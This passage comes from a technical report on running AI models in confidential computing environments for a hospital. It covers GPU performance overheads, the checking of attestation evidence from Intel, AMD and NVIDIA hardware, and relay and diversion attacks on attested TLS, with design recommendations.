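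| Fine-tuning on eight GPUs | H200 and B300 | 18–32% | Verma and Drean |

NVIDIA has an interest in reporting small losses, but its results broadly agree with those of Asad and Grunseid for patched software. It advertises "up to 98%" of ordinary performance, but the lowest result in its own tests was 92.5%. Losses were smaller with 8,192-token prompts than with 1,024-token prompts when there were 16 or more simultaneous requests, but slightly larger when there were 4 or 8.

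The H100 figures come from an independent test on a rented Google Cloud machine. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as shares of confidential throughput. As shares of ordinary throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and 40 in ordinary mode, so a test at low load would overestimate how many users it could serve in confidential mode. The test did not measure where the time went, so it is hard to know how much of the loss better software would recover.

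Small models with short prompts lose the most speed, because the fixed overhead of each step is large relative to its computation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of 35 to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. Processing more requests together reduced the loss.

Older figures can also understate the loss on faster GPUs. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner, so the fixed delays added by the protection take up a larger share of the time. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss below 7% for most queries. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the faster B300, using the same model and serving program.

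Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first. This is a sensible starting point for the hospital, which can reduce the reserve if its own tests show a smaller loss.

### Loading a model

A model with 72 billion parameters at one byte each has 72 gigabytes of weights. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for encrypted copies to one B200, so loading would take at least:

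72 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 7.2 seconds

At the ordinary speed of 51.6 gigabytes per second, it would take 1.4 seconds. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the confidential speed as 3.5 gigabytes per second, at which it would take 21 seconds, and doesn't explain the difference.

The loading software can affect load time more than the connection does. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model on a B300 with vLLM's default loader, but only 8.4 seconds with a loader that divides the copy among several CUDA contexts (separate sessions on the GPU). Load time matters a great deal if an operator often switches models or needs to recover quickly from a failure, but little if the weights stay on the GPU for weeks.

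### Training and traffic between hosts

Training on eight B200s with 16-bit numbers took 10 to 13% longer in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of this slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. With an 8-bit format, each step took 24% longer.

Verma and Drean found larger slowdowns when they fine-tuned existing models on eight GPUs. Throughput fell by 18 to 21% when they updated all the weights, and by 30 to 32% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA slowed more because each step has less computation but still needs much of the same coordination.

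Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, where training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers, so they imitated the encryption in their own software, and their result is weak evidence about how Blackwell's dedicated hardware performs. They also found that combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones reduced the slowdown for their largest model from about 42 times to 3.

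Larger training runs need several hosts. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly and send the data to another server, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA (2025), in its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, lists this as unsupported in confidential mode. The card is outside the TEE, so the GPU has to keep it out of protected memory. The data takes a longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts the data and copies it through the staging buffer to its virtual machine, which decrypts it.
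2. The virtual machine encrypts the data again for the network and sends it.
3. The virtual machine on the other host decrypts the data, then encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. That GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

If two hosts with eight GPUs each train a 41-billion-parameter model, they must exchange updates after each step. At two bytes per parameter, these updates total 82 gigabytes, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU. Copying this out of a GPU and copying the other host's share back in would take about two seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. On the B200 server, a step for a model of this size took 15.8 seconds, so as a rough estimate, the copying alone would add about 13% to the step time unless the software overlapped it with computation. Encrypting the data and sending it over the network would add more.

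No measurements of confidential training speed across several hosts seem to be available. Asad and Grunseid explain the problem but did not test it, Yin and Wang leave it to future work, and Lee and colleagues tested only up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang do report one warning sign from a single machine, where turning off NVLink made NVIDIA's communication library fall back to a path that ran at about 10 megabytes per second. At that speed, transferring 10 gigabytes would take 17 minutes.

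Until someone publishes better evidence, the hospital should keep each copy of a model within one host and use its three sites for separate copies. For now, it should also avoid designs that run prefill on one server and decoding on another, since these also depend on fast transfers between servers.

### Settings to check first

1. Turn on CUDA graphs and capture as much of each step as possible. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without them added 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown in decoding.
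2. Check that the serving software has the worker thread for copying tokens back. If it doesn't, compare throughput with asynchronous scheduling on and off.
3. Keep the weights and the model's working memory of each conversation on the GPU. When Yin and Wang restored that working memory from the processor's side, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.
4. Split the model across no more GPUs than it needs.
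5. Use OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer, which encrypts faster, and turn on persistence mode. Without persistence mode, the driver can discard its session keys when the GPU is idle, and the GPU then needs a reset before it can start a new session.
6. Check that the software which selects GPU routines uses the GPU's global timer. The usual CUDA timers are unreliable in confidential mode and can lead it to pick slow routines.
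7. Test speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. On one Blackwell GPU, it raised the slowdown that Verma and Drean measured from 21–26% to about 70%.

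## Checking the evidence from a machine before trusting it

Before the hospital sends scans to a machine, it needs to know that the machine has the hardware it chose and is running the software it approved. Besides checking the signature on the evidence, the verifier has to check for old firmware, the wrong software and disabled protection, because genuine hardware can have any of these problems and still produce a valid signature.

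### The verifier's procedure

For a confidential virtual machine with GPUs, the verifier works through these steps:

1. Issue a nonce (the usual name for the single-use challenge) and set a time when it expires.
2. Collect a report from the processor and one from each GPU, all answering that nonce.
3. Check each certificate chain up to a root certificate that the verifier already holds, and check whether the chip maker has revoked any certificate in it.
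4. Check the signature on each report and confirm that the nonce matches.
5. Compare the firmware versions and measurements with reference values.
6. Confirm that debug mode is off on the processor and every GPU.
7. Apply the policy, which sets out what the relying party will accept.
8. Issue a signed result that expires soon.

In step 3, the verifier must not download the root certificate with the rest of the chain. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) recommends shipping a known copy with the verifier, because a network attacker could substitute a false root. The verifier then fetches the certificate for that particular chip and firmware version. AMD processors derive a different signing key for each firmware version, so the certificate also confirms the version number in the report.

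Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA GPU's certificate chain has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. Because an attacker may have altered the driver, NVIDIA's verifier discards the root certificate the driver supplies and uses its own copy. It then queries NVIDIA's online service to check whether each certificate is still valid. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results the verifier can produce, this query has its own nonce, which stops an attacker from replaying a response from before a certificate was revoked.

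Intel publishes data on which firmware versions have known flaws, and the verifier uses this data to give the machine a status. Intel defines "UpToDate" as fully patched, with no known security advisories that apply. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the firmware is current, but some flaws need a fix in the software inside the virtual machine. "ConfigurationNeeded" means the operator has to change a hardware setting, and "OutOfDate" means the machine lacks security updates. A verifier with an old copy of Intel's data could rate a vulnerable machine as up to date, so it should refresh the data regularly.

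### How a measurement builds up

A machine loads many components as it starts, but its protected hardware keeps only a few measurements. It combines the components' hashes using the extend rule:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose a machine loads firmware, then a kernel, then a settings file. Its measurement register starts at zero and changes three times:

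1. R1 = H(0 || H(firmware))
2. R2 = H(R1 || H(kernel))
3. R3 = H(R2 || H(settings))

If someone changes one byte of the kernel, R1 stays the same but R2 changes. R3 then changes too, even though the settings file is unchanged. Loading the settings before the kernel would also give a different R3. The firmware measures the kernel before starting it, so an altered kernel cannot prevent its own measurement. It cannot restore the expected value afterwards either, because software can extend the register but not set it directly.

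A verifier cannot tell from a wrong R3 alone which component changed, so machines usually keep an event log that lists the component hashes in order. The verifier applies the extend rule to the log and compares the result with the signed register value. If they match, the log is accurate, and the verifier can look for the entry that differs from its reference value.

Intel's TDX has one register for the initial contents of the virtual machine and four that software can extend. AMD's SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement, which the chip's security co-processor builds one memory page at a time. As Asad and colleagues explain, each step combines the previous value with the hash of the page's contents and the page's address, type and access permissions. The same code at a different address therefore gives a different measurement.

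The launch measurement normally covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and the small file system that the kernel uses while starting. It does not cover the model's weights or programs that the machine later reads from disk or downloads. To cover files on disk, the operator can put a hash representing the whole file system on the kernel's command line. The kernel checks each block against this hash when reading it, so the launch measurement indirectly covers that file system.

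Models and other components that change frequently need separate measurements. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs many AI agents in one confidential virtual machine, because starting a new one would take about 18 seconds per agent. The system reuses the measurements of the hardware and shared software, and measures only the parts that differ between agents.

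### Fields that matter in each report

Intel calls a signed TDX report a quote. The table shows where a verifier finds the main information in a quote and in the AMD and NVIDIA equivalents.

| What to check | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report | NVIDIA GPU report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the virtual machine | MRTD and RTMR0–3 | MEASUREMENT | Not covered |
| Settings supplied at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA | Not covered |
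| Chip maker's firmware | MRSEAM (the TDX module) and TEE_TCB_SVN | REPORTED_TCB and CURRENT_TCB | 64 measurement records, plus driver and VBIOS versions |
| Debug mode | Debug bit in the attributes must be 0 | DEBUG bit in POLICY must be 0 | Verifier's "dbgstat" result must be "disabled" |
| Answer to the nonce | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | Nonce field |

The debug check matters because the hypervisor can read a TDX virtual machine's private memory and processor state when debugging is on. Even then, the quote's signature and software measurements may still be correct.

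AMD's two firmware fields can differ after an update. CURRENT_TCB gives the versions now running, while REPORTED_TCB gives the versions that the signing key is based on. REPORTED_TCB may lag until AMD has made new certificates available, so the verifier should apply its minimum version to that field. A third field, COMMITTED_TCB, gives the oldest version the operator can return to. Newer AMD processors arrange these version numbers differently, so a verifier has to identify the processor family before reading them.

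Version 5 of the AMD report also lists which security mitigations were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. This lets a verifier distinguish machines that have a fix switched on from those that only have newer firmware. Another field, PLATFORM_INFO, shows whether the processor completed a start-up check for different memory addresses that point to the same location.

The REPORTDATA and REPORT_DATA fields each hold 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can choose. They are too small for the nonce and everything else the software may want to include, such as a key for the connection, so the software usually combines these items and puts their hash in the field.

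### Joining the processor and GPU evidence

The processor and GPU sign their reports with different keys, and composite attestation checks these reports together. Intel's Trust Authority service does this by checking the TDX quote and forwarding the evidence from up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA's verifier (Intel, 2026). Intel also offers a GPU-only check but warns that it is incomplete.

Even two valid reports do not show that the two chips are working together. Suppose a dishonest operator has one server with a genuine TDX processor and an ordinary GPU, and another with an H100 in confidential mode. The operator sends the hospital's nonce to both, then returns the processor report from the first and the GPU report from the second. Both reports have valid signatures and the correct nonce, but the hospital's scans would go to the unprotected GPU. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues,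 2025) describes a similar mix-and-match attack and a defence that ties a virtual machine's report to evidence from a security chip in the same server.

Approved software inside the virtual machine can bind the processor and GPU reports like this:

1. The GPU driver requests a report from the GPU that the workload will use.
2. The software hashes the GPU report with the nonce and puts the result in the processor report's 64-byte field.
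3. The processor signs its report.
4. The verifier calculates the same hash from the GPU report it received and checks that the two match.

If the operator substitutes another GPU report after step 3, the hashes no longer match. If the operator changes the software to skip step 1, the virtual machine's measurement changes. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a network that rents GPUs from anonymous owners, putting NVIDIA's attestation report and details of the machine in the TDX quote's user data.

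This method works only if the processor's measurement covers the GPU driver, either directly or through the hash of the file system. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user loaded a modified driver and found that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. The driver holds the keys for the connection to the GPU, so a malicious driver could expose the scans while both chips produced valid reports.

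Operators can also bind together the evidence from all the devices in a server. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes that the server's root of trust sign one token containing a hash of each device's evidence. The verifier must still check each device's own signature and nonce, or someone could combine new evidence about the server with an old GPU report. The proposal does not prove which slot a GPU occupies or prevent a relay attack on the GPU's connection. It is meant for checking the operator's equipment and leaves attestation by tenants to other standards.

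*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, 2026) proposes a common format for the result of a joint TDX and GPU check. An optional field shows whether the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" or "unknown". The hospital should release secrets only if the value is "true".

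The design also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. Splitting a model across several GPUs breaks this assumption, so the hospital would need further evidence that the links are protected.

### Where reference values come from

The maker of each component normally supplies its reference values. NVIDIA publishes a signed Reference Integrity Manifest for each release of its GPU driver and VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier reads the version numbers in the GPU report, fetches the matching manifests and compares the report's measurements with the manifests' reference values.

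The verifier chooses the manifest by version, so old but genuine firmware can match the manifest for its own version. The hospital's policy therefore needs to require minimum driver and VBIOS versions as well as matching measurements.

Manufacturers have used different formats for these files. The IETF's proposed common format is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which can hold reference values and other signed statements from manufacturers, distributors or device owners. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) reached its twelfth draft in November and is not yet a standard. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) adapts the format for Arm's confidential virtual machines.

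NVIDIA has started to use CoRIM, mainly for its networking products. An IETF wiki page with data from April 2025 lists only one NVIDIA product using the format, a network card. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now covers several network chips and the NVLink 6 switch. For now, a verifier may have to read both CoRIM and the older format that NVIDIA uses for GPUs.

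Manufacturers cannot supply every reference value. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* gives only the measurements in a server's Trusted Platform Module that stay the same across machines and configurations. The hospital and model company also have to calculate the expected measurement of their own virtual machine. A tool for SEV-SNP does this from the firmware, kernel, initial file system, command line and number of virtual processors. The same image therefore needs different reference values for 8 and 16 virtual processors.

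They should calculate this value before the operator receives the image. Copying it from a running machine is easier, but if someone has already altered that machine, the altered software becomes the reference. Patidar and colleagues calculate the expected TDX measurement while creating each image and store it with the disk's decryption key.

The hospital also needs to know that the approved source code produced the measured image. A reproducible build gives the same file, byte for byte, from the same source and build process, so the hospital and the model company can build the image separately and compare hashes. An automatic library update or a timestamp inside a program is enough to make the hashes differ. Without a reproducible build, the hospital has to trust whoever built the image.

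### Exact hashes or signed software

The strictest policy accepts only images whose hashes are on a list, but the hospital then has to add a new hash for every software update. The alternative is to accept any image that a trusted organisation has signed.

With SEV-SNP, a virtual machine's owner can supply an Identity Block, a signed statement of the measurement and settings they expect. The security co-processor compares the virtual machine with this statement at launch and does not let it run if anything differs. Later attestation reports include a hash of the signing key, so a verifier can check for an approved key instead of an exact measurement.

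Signed software is easier to update, but it gives more power to whoever holds the key. The model company could sign a new version that copies the scans, and the hospital's verifier would accept it without anyone at the hospital reading the code. A policy based only on the key would also accept old versions with known flaws. The Identity Block includes a security version number, which lets the verifier refuse old versions.

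Exact hashes are safer for the hospital because it and the model company distrust each other. A company that runs its own software across thousands of machines may reasonably prefer signatures. During an update, the hospital can accept both the old and new hashes, then remove the old one once every site has switched.

### Choosing who runs the verifier

The hospital already trusts Intel and NVIDIA to make secure chips, so using their verifiers requires little extra trust, but it does make the hospital dependent on their services. If NVIDIA's verifier is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce may expire during the delay. Intel recommends giving its service an NVIDIA access key, because NVIDIA does not guarantee availability without one. AMD supplies certificates and revocation lists, but someone else has to run the verifier.

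A cloud provider's verifier may be the easiest to set up, because the provider knows the firmware it adds to each virtual machine, but the hospital would still have to trust the provider. An independent verifier suits the hospital and the model company better if both trust it. It has to support every cloud they use, since Intel notes that Azure and Google Cloud have different chains of trust.

The hospital can also run a verifier itself. Intel states that anyone can verify a TDX quote and decide which checks to make. Running a GPU verifier locally gives less independence because it still relies on NVIDIA's online services for manifests and revocation, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. NVIDIA has deprecated its older local verifier and Python tools, so new systems should use their C++ replacement.

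According to Red Hat, its version of Trustee, an open-source key broker and verifier, checks the processor evidence itself and by default sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA to be checked. The list of reference values for the processor starts out empty, so the hospital has to fill it in. Trustee then applies separate policies to the processor and the GPU, and by default releases a secret only if both pass.

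Intel's service can work on the passport model, where the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to each relying party. The relying party must check who signed the result, when it expires, whether it includes the right nonce and which policy the verifier applied. Trustee follows the background-check model, which is better for decryption keys because the party releasing the secret contacts the verifier and controls the policy.

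Many verifiers issue their results as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), the IETF's format for signed statements about a device. Devices can also use this format for evidence, as in the token that Sun and colleagues propose. Trustee uses a version for results that has an overall status and an entry for each component, and so do Kostal and colleagues.

A relying party should check the individual category scores as well as the overall status. In Red Hat's sample token, the processor's status is "affirming", the value for a component that passed. But five of the eight categories under that status, including the file system, have a score of 0, which means the verifier reached no conclusion about them.

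The result should also expire quickly, because the machine may change after the check. The sample token from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours. A few minutes would normally be enough for releasing a key, though longer workloads need repeated checks.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

A stale nonce should show up as a mismatch, but only if someone compares it with the original. NVIDIA's result includes a field that shows whether the nonce in the report matches the one given to the GPU, but this field can be "true" even if the hospital never issued that nonce. In Intel's GPU-only option, for example, software on the machine generates the nonce. The hospital should compare the nonce in the result with the one it sent and reject any nonce it has seen before.

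A missing GPU check is harder to notice, because the processor's part of the result may show no problems. The result will have no GPU entry, or fewer entries than GPUs in use. A policy that requires every listed GPU to pass will accept an empty list, so it must also count the entries. For each GPU, the hospital should confirm that debugging is disabled, secure boot is on and the measurements match the expected values. It should also look for NVIDIA's attestation warning, which appears when the company has put a certificate on hold.

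A verifier can return a positive overall result for a machine with out-of-date firmware. In the sample token from Kostal and colleagues, the TDX entry is "affirming" even though its firmware status is "OutOfDate" and it lists two security advisories. The GPU entry is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or some of its firmware. The token is only an illustration, and its fields give conflicting GPU models, but anyone who copied its apparent policy would accept a machine with known flaws. The hospital's own policy should check the firmware status and refuse components without reference values.

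A measurement stays the same when someone changes a setting it doesn't cover, even an important one. Schambach and colleagues give an example from Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing applications across servers, where an administrator with full access can open a command prompt inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. To limit this, they measure the application separately, release keys only to it, and stop the operating system from copying its memory.

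Red Hat's software measures the settings supplied at launch, and the hospital can compare that measurement with its approved file. To find other settings that the measurements don't cover, the hospital can change one security setting at a time on a test machine and request a new report after each change. If no measurement changes, the verifier cannot detect a change to that setting, and the hospital should build the setting into the measured image.

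## Binding the evidence to the connection and releasing the keys

The hospital's verifier can accept evidence from one machine while the hospital's scans go to another. Connections to a rented server usually pass through gateways and load balancers that the operator controls. One of these could forward the hospital's challenge to a genuine TEE, return its evidence, and terminate the encrypted connection itself. It could then copy each scan and forward it to the real service, so the hospital would still get correct results. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. To prevent it, the hospital needs proof that its connection terminates inside the TEE that produced the evidence.

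### How attested TLS works

TLS is the protocol that protects most internet connections. In its current version, 1.3, a connection normally starts like this:

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends a key share, g^x.
2. The server picks its own secret y and replies with g^y. Both sides can now compute the shared secret g^xy, but someone who sees only the two key shares cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the certificate's private key.
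4. Both sides confirm that they saw the same messages, and use keys derived from g^xy to encrypt the data that follows.

The server uses its certificate key only for signing, so someone who steals the key cannot decrypt connections to the real server. They can, however, impersonate the server in a new connection by using their own key share.

Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this exchange. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server in Intel's RA-TLS puts the evidence inside its certificate. The server makes this certificate before the client connects, so the evidence isn't a response to a challenge from the client. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM (2026) show how an attacker can replay the evidence.

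Attesting during the handshake solves the replay problem, because the client can send a nonce in its first message. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, worked this way up to version 0.8.2. Its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, give the steps:

1. The client sends a 64-byte nonce.
2. The server, running in a confidential virtual machine, creates a new key pair for this connection.
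3. It requests a report from the processor with the hash of the public key and the nonce in the 64-byte field.
4. It puts the report in its certificate and signs the handshake with the new private key.
5. The client recalculates the hash and checks the report against its policy.

A server can also attest after the handshake. The two sides first set up an ordinary TLS connection, and the server then sends evidence that includes a value derived from that connection's secrets. This takes an extra exchange of messages before the client can send anything secret.

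| When the server attests | Example | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel RA-TLS | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | Cocos AI up to 0.8.2 | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | The IETF proposal "expat" | None reported, but formal analysis is unfinished |

### Diversion to another server

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol that attests during the handshake. Both replace the ordinary certificate, which names the server, with evidence about the server's software. Any TEE running the same software can supply equally good evidence, so someone who controls the network can carry out a diversion attack by sending the client to a different server.

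If the operator diverted scans from one of its sites to another, the scans would still be in a TEE, but perhaps in a place where the hospital is not allowed to process them. The danger is greater if an attacker has broken into a TEE anywhere, because the attacker could divert the hospital's connections to that TEE.

The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring both the evidence and an ordinary certificate for the server's name. The name should belong to the hospital or the model company, since an operator that controls the name could get a certificate for any machine. The certificate's private key should also stay inside the TEE.

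### Relaying evidence from a genuine server

In a relay attack, an attacker passes off genuine evidence from one machine as evidence for a connection to another. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks on attestation during the handshake, starting from a design that already prevented diversion. They used ProVerif, a tool that assumes the underlying cryptography is sound and searches for message sequences that would let an attacker defeat a stated goal. Their model covers TLS 1.3 connections that use a new key exchange and authenticate only the server.

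The goal was that whenever a client accepts a piece of evidence, the client and the machine that produced it share the same connection secret. The researchers defined three levels, depending on which secret the two must share:

- **Level 1:** the shared secret g^xy
- **Level 2:** the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages
- **Level 3:** the key that encrypts the client's application data, such as the hospital's scans

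Reaching one level implies reaching those below it.

The tests covered seven values that a server could put in its evidence. Four were single items: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the early exporter (computed from the client's first message), and the server's public key. The other three were combinations of the attestation nonce, the early exporter, and the public key. Sardar (2026) reported in a message to an IETF mailing list, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that none of the methods reached even level 1.

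The attacker's task depends on how the evidence is bound to the connection. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, bound it using only the client's TLS nonce. In the model, an attacker can copy this nonce into a separate connection to a genuine server, collect the evidence and show it to the client without stealing a key.

Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium combined an attestation nonce with the server's public key. Meta's updated specification does the same. An attacker then also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake, but an attacker who has it can substitute a new key share and decrypt everything the client sends.

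The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack. According to Sardar, its review did not use formal methods.

### Counting the advisories

The IETF draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) includes a running list of published advisories. Version 28, from September 2026, has 14 entries, of which three are rated critical, ten high and one medium on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for rating vulnerabilities.

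There are fewer flaws than entries. CVE-2026-33697, Cocos AI's first advisory, and an entry in the EU's vulnerability database all describe the same flaw. Five more entries report the same mistake in five packages from one company, Privasys. The highest-scoring entry, at 9.0 to 10.0, concerns Contrast's generated policies, which fail to detect some substituted software images. That flaw is serious, but it is not evidence against attesting during the handshake.

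The list has probably grown since then. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Privasys's enclave-os-virtual that was published in October. The CVE number may be a new one for a problem that Privasys disclosed in September.

Several developers have changed their designs. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake, and the Consortium archived its proof of concept. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* reports that version 0.9.0 reaches level 2. The September draft still lists Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

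### Testing the claims about the flaw

The draft calls on developers to move urgently to attestation after the handshake. Its main argument is that the key for application data depends on handshake messages the server sends after its evidence, so the evidence cannot contain anything derived from that key. This rules out level 3 for evidence sent in the handshake.

It does not show that every such design lets an attacker read the data. The application key also depends on g^xy, which an attacker cannot compute without x or y. If the evidence proves that y is inside the TEE, an attacker elsewhere should be unable to decrypt the scans. None of the seven methods puts the server's key share in the evidence, so the ProVerif results do not settle whether this approach works. The researchers' proposed fix also operates during the handshake and reaches level 2, which they consider insufficient.

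People choosing a protocol should know that Sardar, the leading critic of attestation during the handshake, also co-wrote one of the competing proposals for attestation after it. In 2024, Sardar recommended attesting during the handshake for its security and speed, and described attestation afterwards as slow. The later formal analysis is a good reason for the change of position.

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), makes the narrower claim that an attacker must first extract the connection's private key. It lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit work a processor does in advance and then discards) as ways to do so. The requirement to extract the key holds for Cocos AI, but not for methods that rely only on the client's nonce.

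Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to steal it during the handshake. Anyone who can do that can probably also read the scans from the same TEE, so the relay attack gains them fairly little. It gains them more if a server uses the same key for months or if someone creates the key outside the TEE. Poor random numbers can also make a key predictable. The IETF draft cites AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the key with an SVSM, a small program that runs inside the confidential virtual machine but is isolated from the machine's operating system.

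CVE-2026-33697 has a CVSS score of 7.5. The draft compares this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware attacks and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because an attacker might need one of those hardware attacks to get the key, and the scoring details in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) specify local access and high attack complexity. Two physical attacks in the comparison have no score because they have no CVE, so the missing scores don't mean they are harmless.

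Vendors emphasise that the hardware still works. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly points out that the research assumes a sound hardware root of trust and genuine evidence. Even under those assumptions, a hospital's scans could go to the wrong machine.

Van Lare works for the confidential computing company Anjuna and recommends the company's approach, which is to attest a TEE, give it a secret, and use that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare argues that an impostor could never get the secret because it could not pass attestation. But a genuine TEE running the same software could pass, even if an attacker had broken into it. The secret also has to reach the right TEE, so this approach still needs a secure link between the evidence and a key. The advantage of the approach is that a system can concentrate its checks on the moment it releases the secret.

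### Attesting after the handshake

TLS lets both ends of a connection derive an additional value, called an exporter, from the connection's secrets. The hospital could use it like this:

1. The hospital connects to the server and checks its ordinary certificate.
2. It sends a nonce over the connection.
3. The server puts a hash of the nonce and its exporter value in the processor's report.
4. The hospital calculates the exporter at its own end and checks that the hash matches.
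5. It sends the scans only if every check passes.

A machine in the middle has one connection to the hospital and another to the genuine server. These connections have different secrets, so their exporter values differ and the genuine server's evidence does not match the hospital's connection. This holds even if the attacker has stolen the certificate key. The hospital can also request new evidence later on the same connection.

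The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is considering how to standardise attested TLS. According to slides by Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. One proposal, expat, attests after the handshake. Another attests during the handshake and again afterwards when the client needs new evidence. Researchers argue that the later attestation may prevent relay attacks by itself, in which case attesting during the handshake adds unnecessary complexity.

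Neither proposal is a finished standard. A talk abstract by Sardar, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, describes expat as still undergoing formal analysis. For now, the hospital should prefer post-handshake attestation that uses an exporter, and ask for a formal analysis of the exact protocol its supplier uses.

### Adding attestation without changing the application

Existing applications may be hard to modify. TLSLatch, the system that Gu, Chen and colleagues built, adds attestation from outside the application and its TLS library. It runs alongside the handshake but delays the client's data until the check is complete:

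1. A program in the confidential virtual machine watches for the server's key share, g^y, and confirms that it belongs to an active connection on that machine.
2. The program gets a report from the processor that includes a hash of the key share.
3. On the client's computer, another program lets the first handshake message through but holds back everything after it.
4. The client's program compares the report with the key share it received and releases the waiting data if they match.

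An attacker who substitutes another key share has no valid evidence for it, and one who forwards the genuine share cannot decrypt the scans because y stays inside the TEE. Gu, Chen and colleagues give a written proof for this case, but not a machine-checked one. The proof assumes that the approved operating system and TLS library handle y correctly, and it excludes resumed connections and data sent before the handshake finishes. An attacker who has the service's certificate key and controls another TEE that the client accepts can still succeed.

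The researchers tested TLSLatch on confidential virtual machines with processors from the Chinese company Hygon. They compared it with TLS+RA, which builds the attestation into the TLS library, and TNG, an open-source gateway. In the TNG setup below, the application's own TLS connection runs inside an attested connection. The times include connecting and sending the stated amount of data in each direction.

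| Method | 1 KB | 64 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS | 2.2 ms | 193.6 ms |
| TLSLatch, server attested | 6.1 ms | 200.4 ms |
| TLSLatch, both sides attested | 8.9 ms | 207.9 ms |
| TLS+RA, both sides attested | 10.3 ms | 206.1 ms |
| Nested TNG, both sides attested | 30.8 ms | 322.3 ms |

Most of TLSLatch's overhead comes from setting up connections, because its client program stops handling the data after the check. Producing a report took about 3.4 milliseconds on average, which limited the server to 271 new connections per second with 64 requests running at once. Neither the delay nor the limit would matter much to a hospital sending scans over a few long connections. The tests did not include a GPU, so a system that also collects GPU evidence for each connection would take longer.

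A batch mode handled 2,894 connections per second, about 94% of the rate for ordinary TLS. But it sends data before checking the evidence, and the oldest connection in each batch waited an average of more than four seconds for confirmation. The hospital should not use it for scans, because they could already have leaked by the time a check failed.

### Releasing the key to a model

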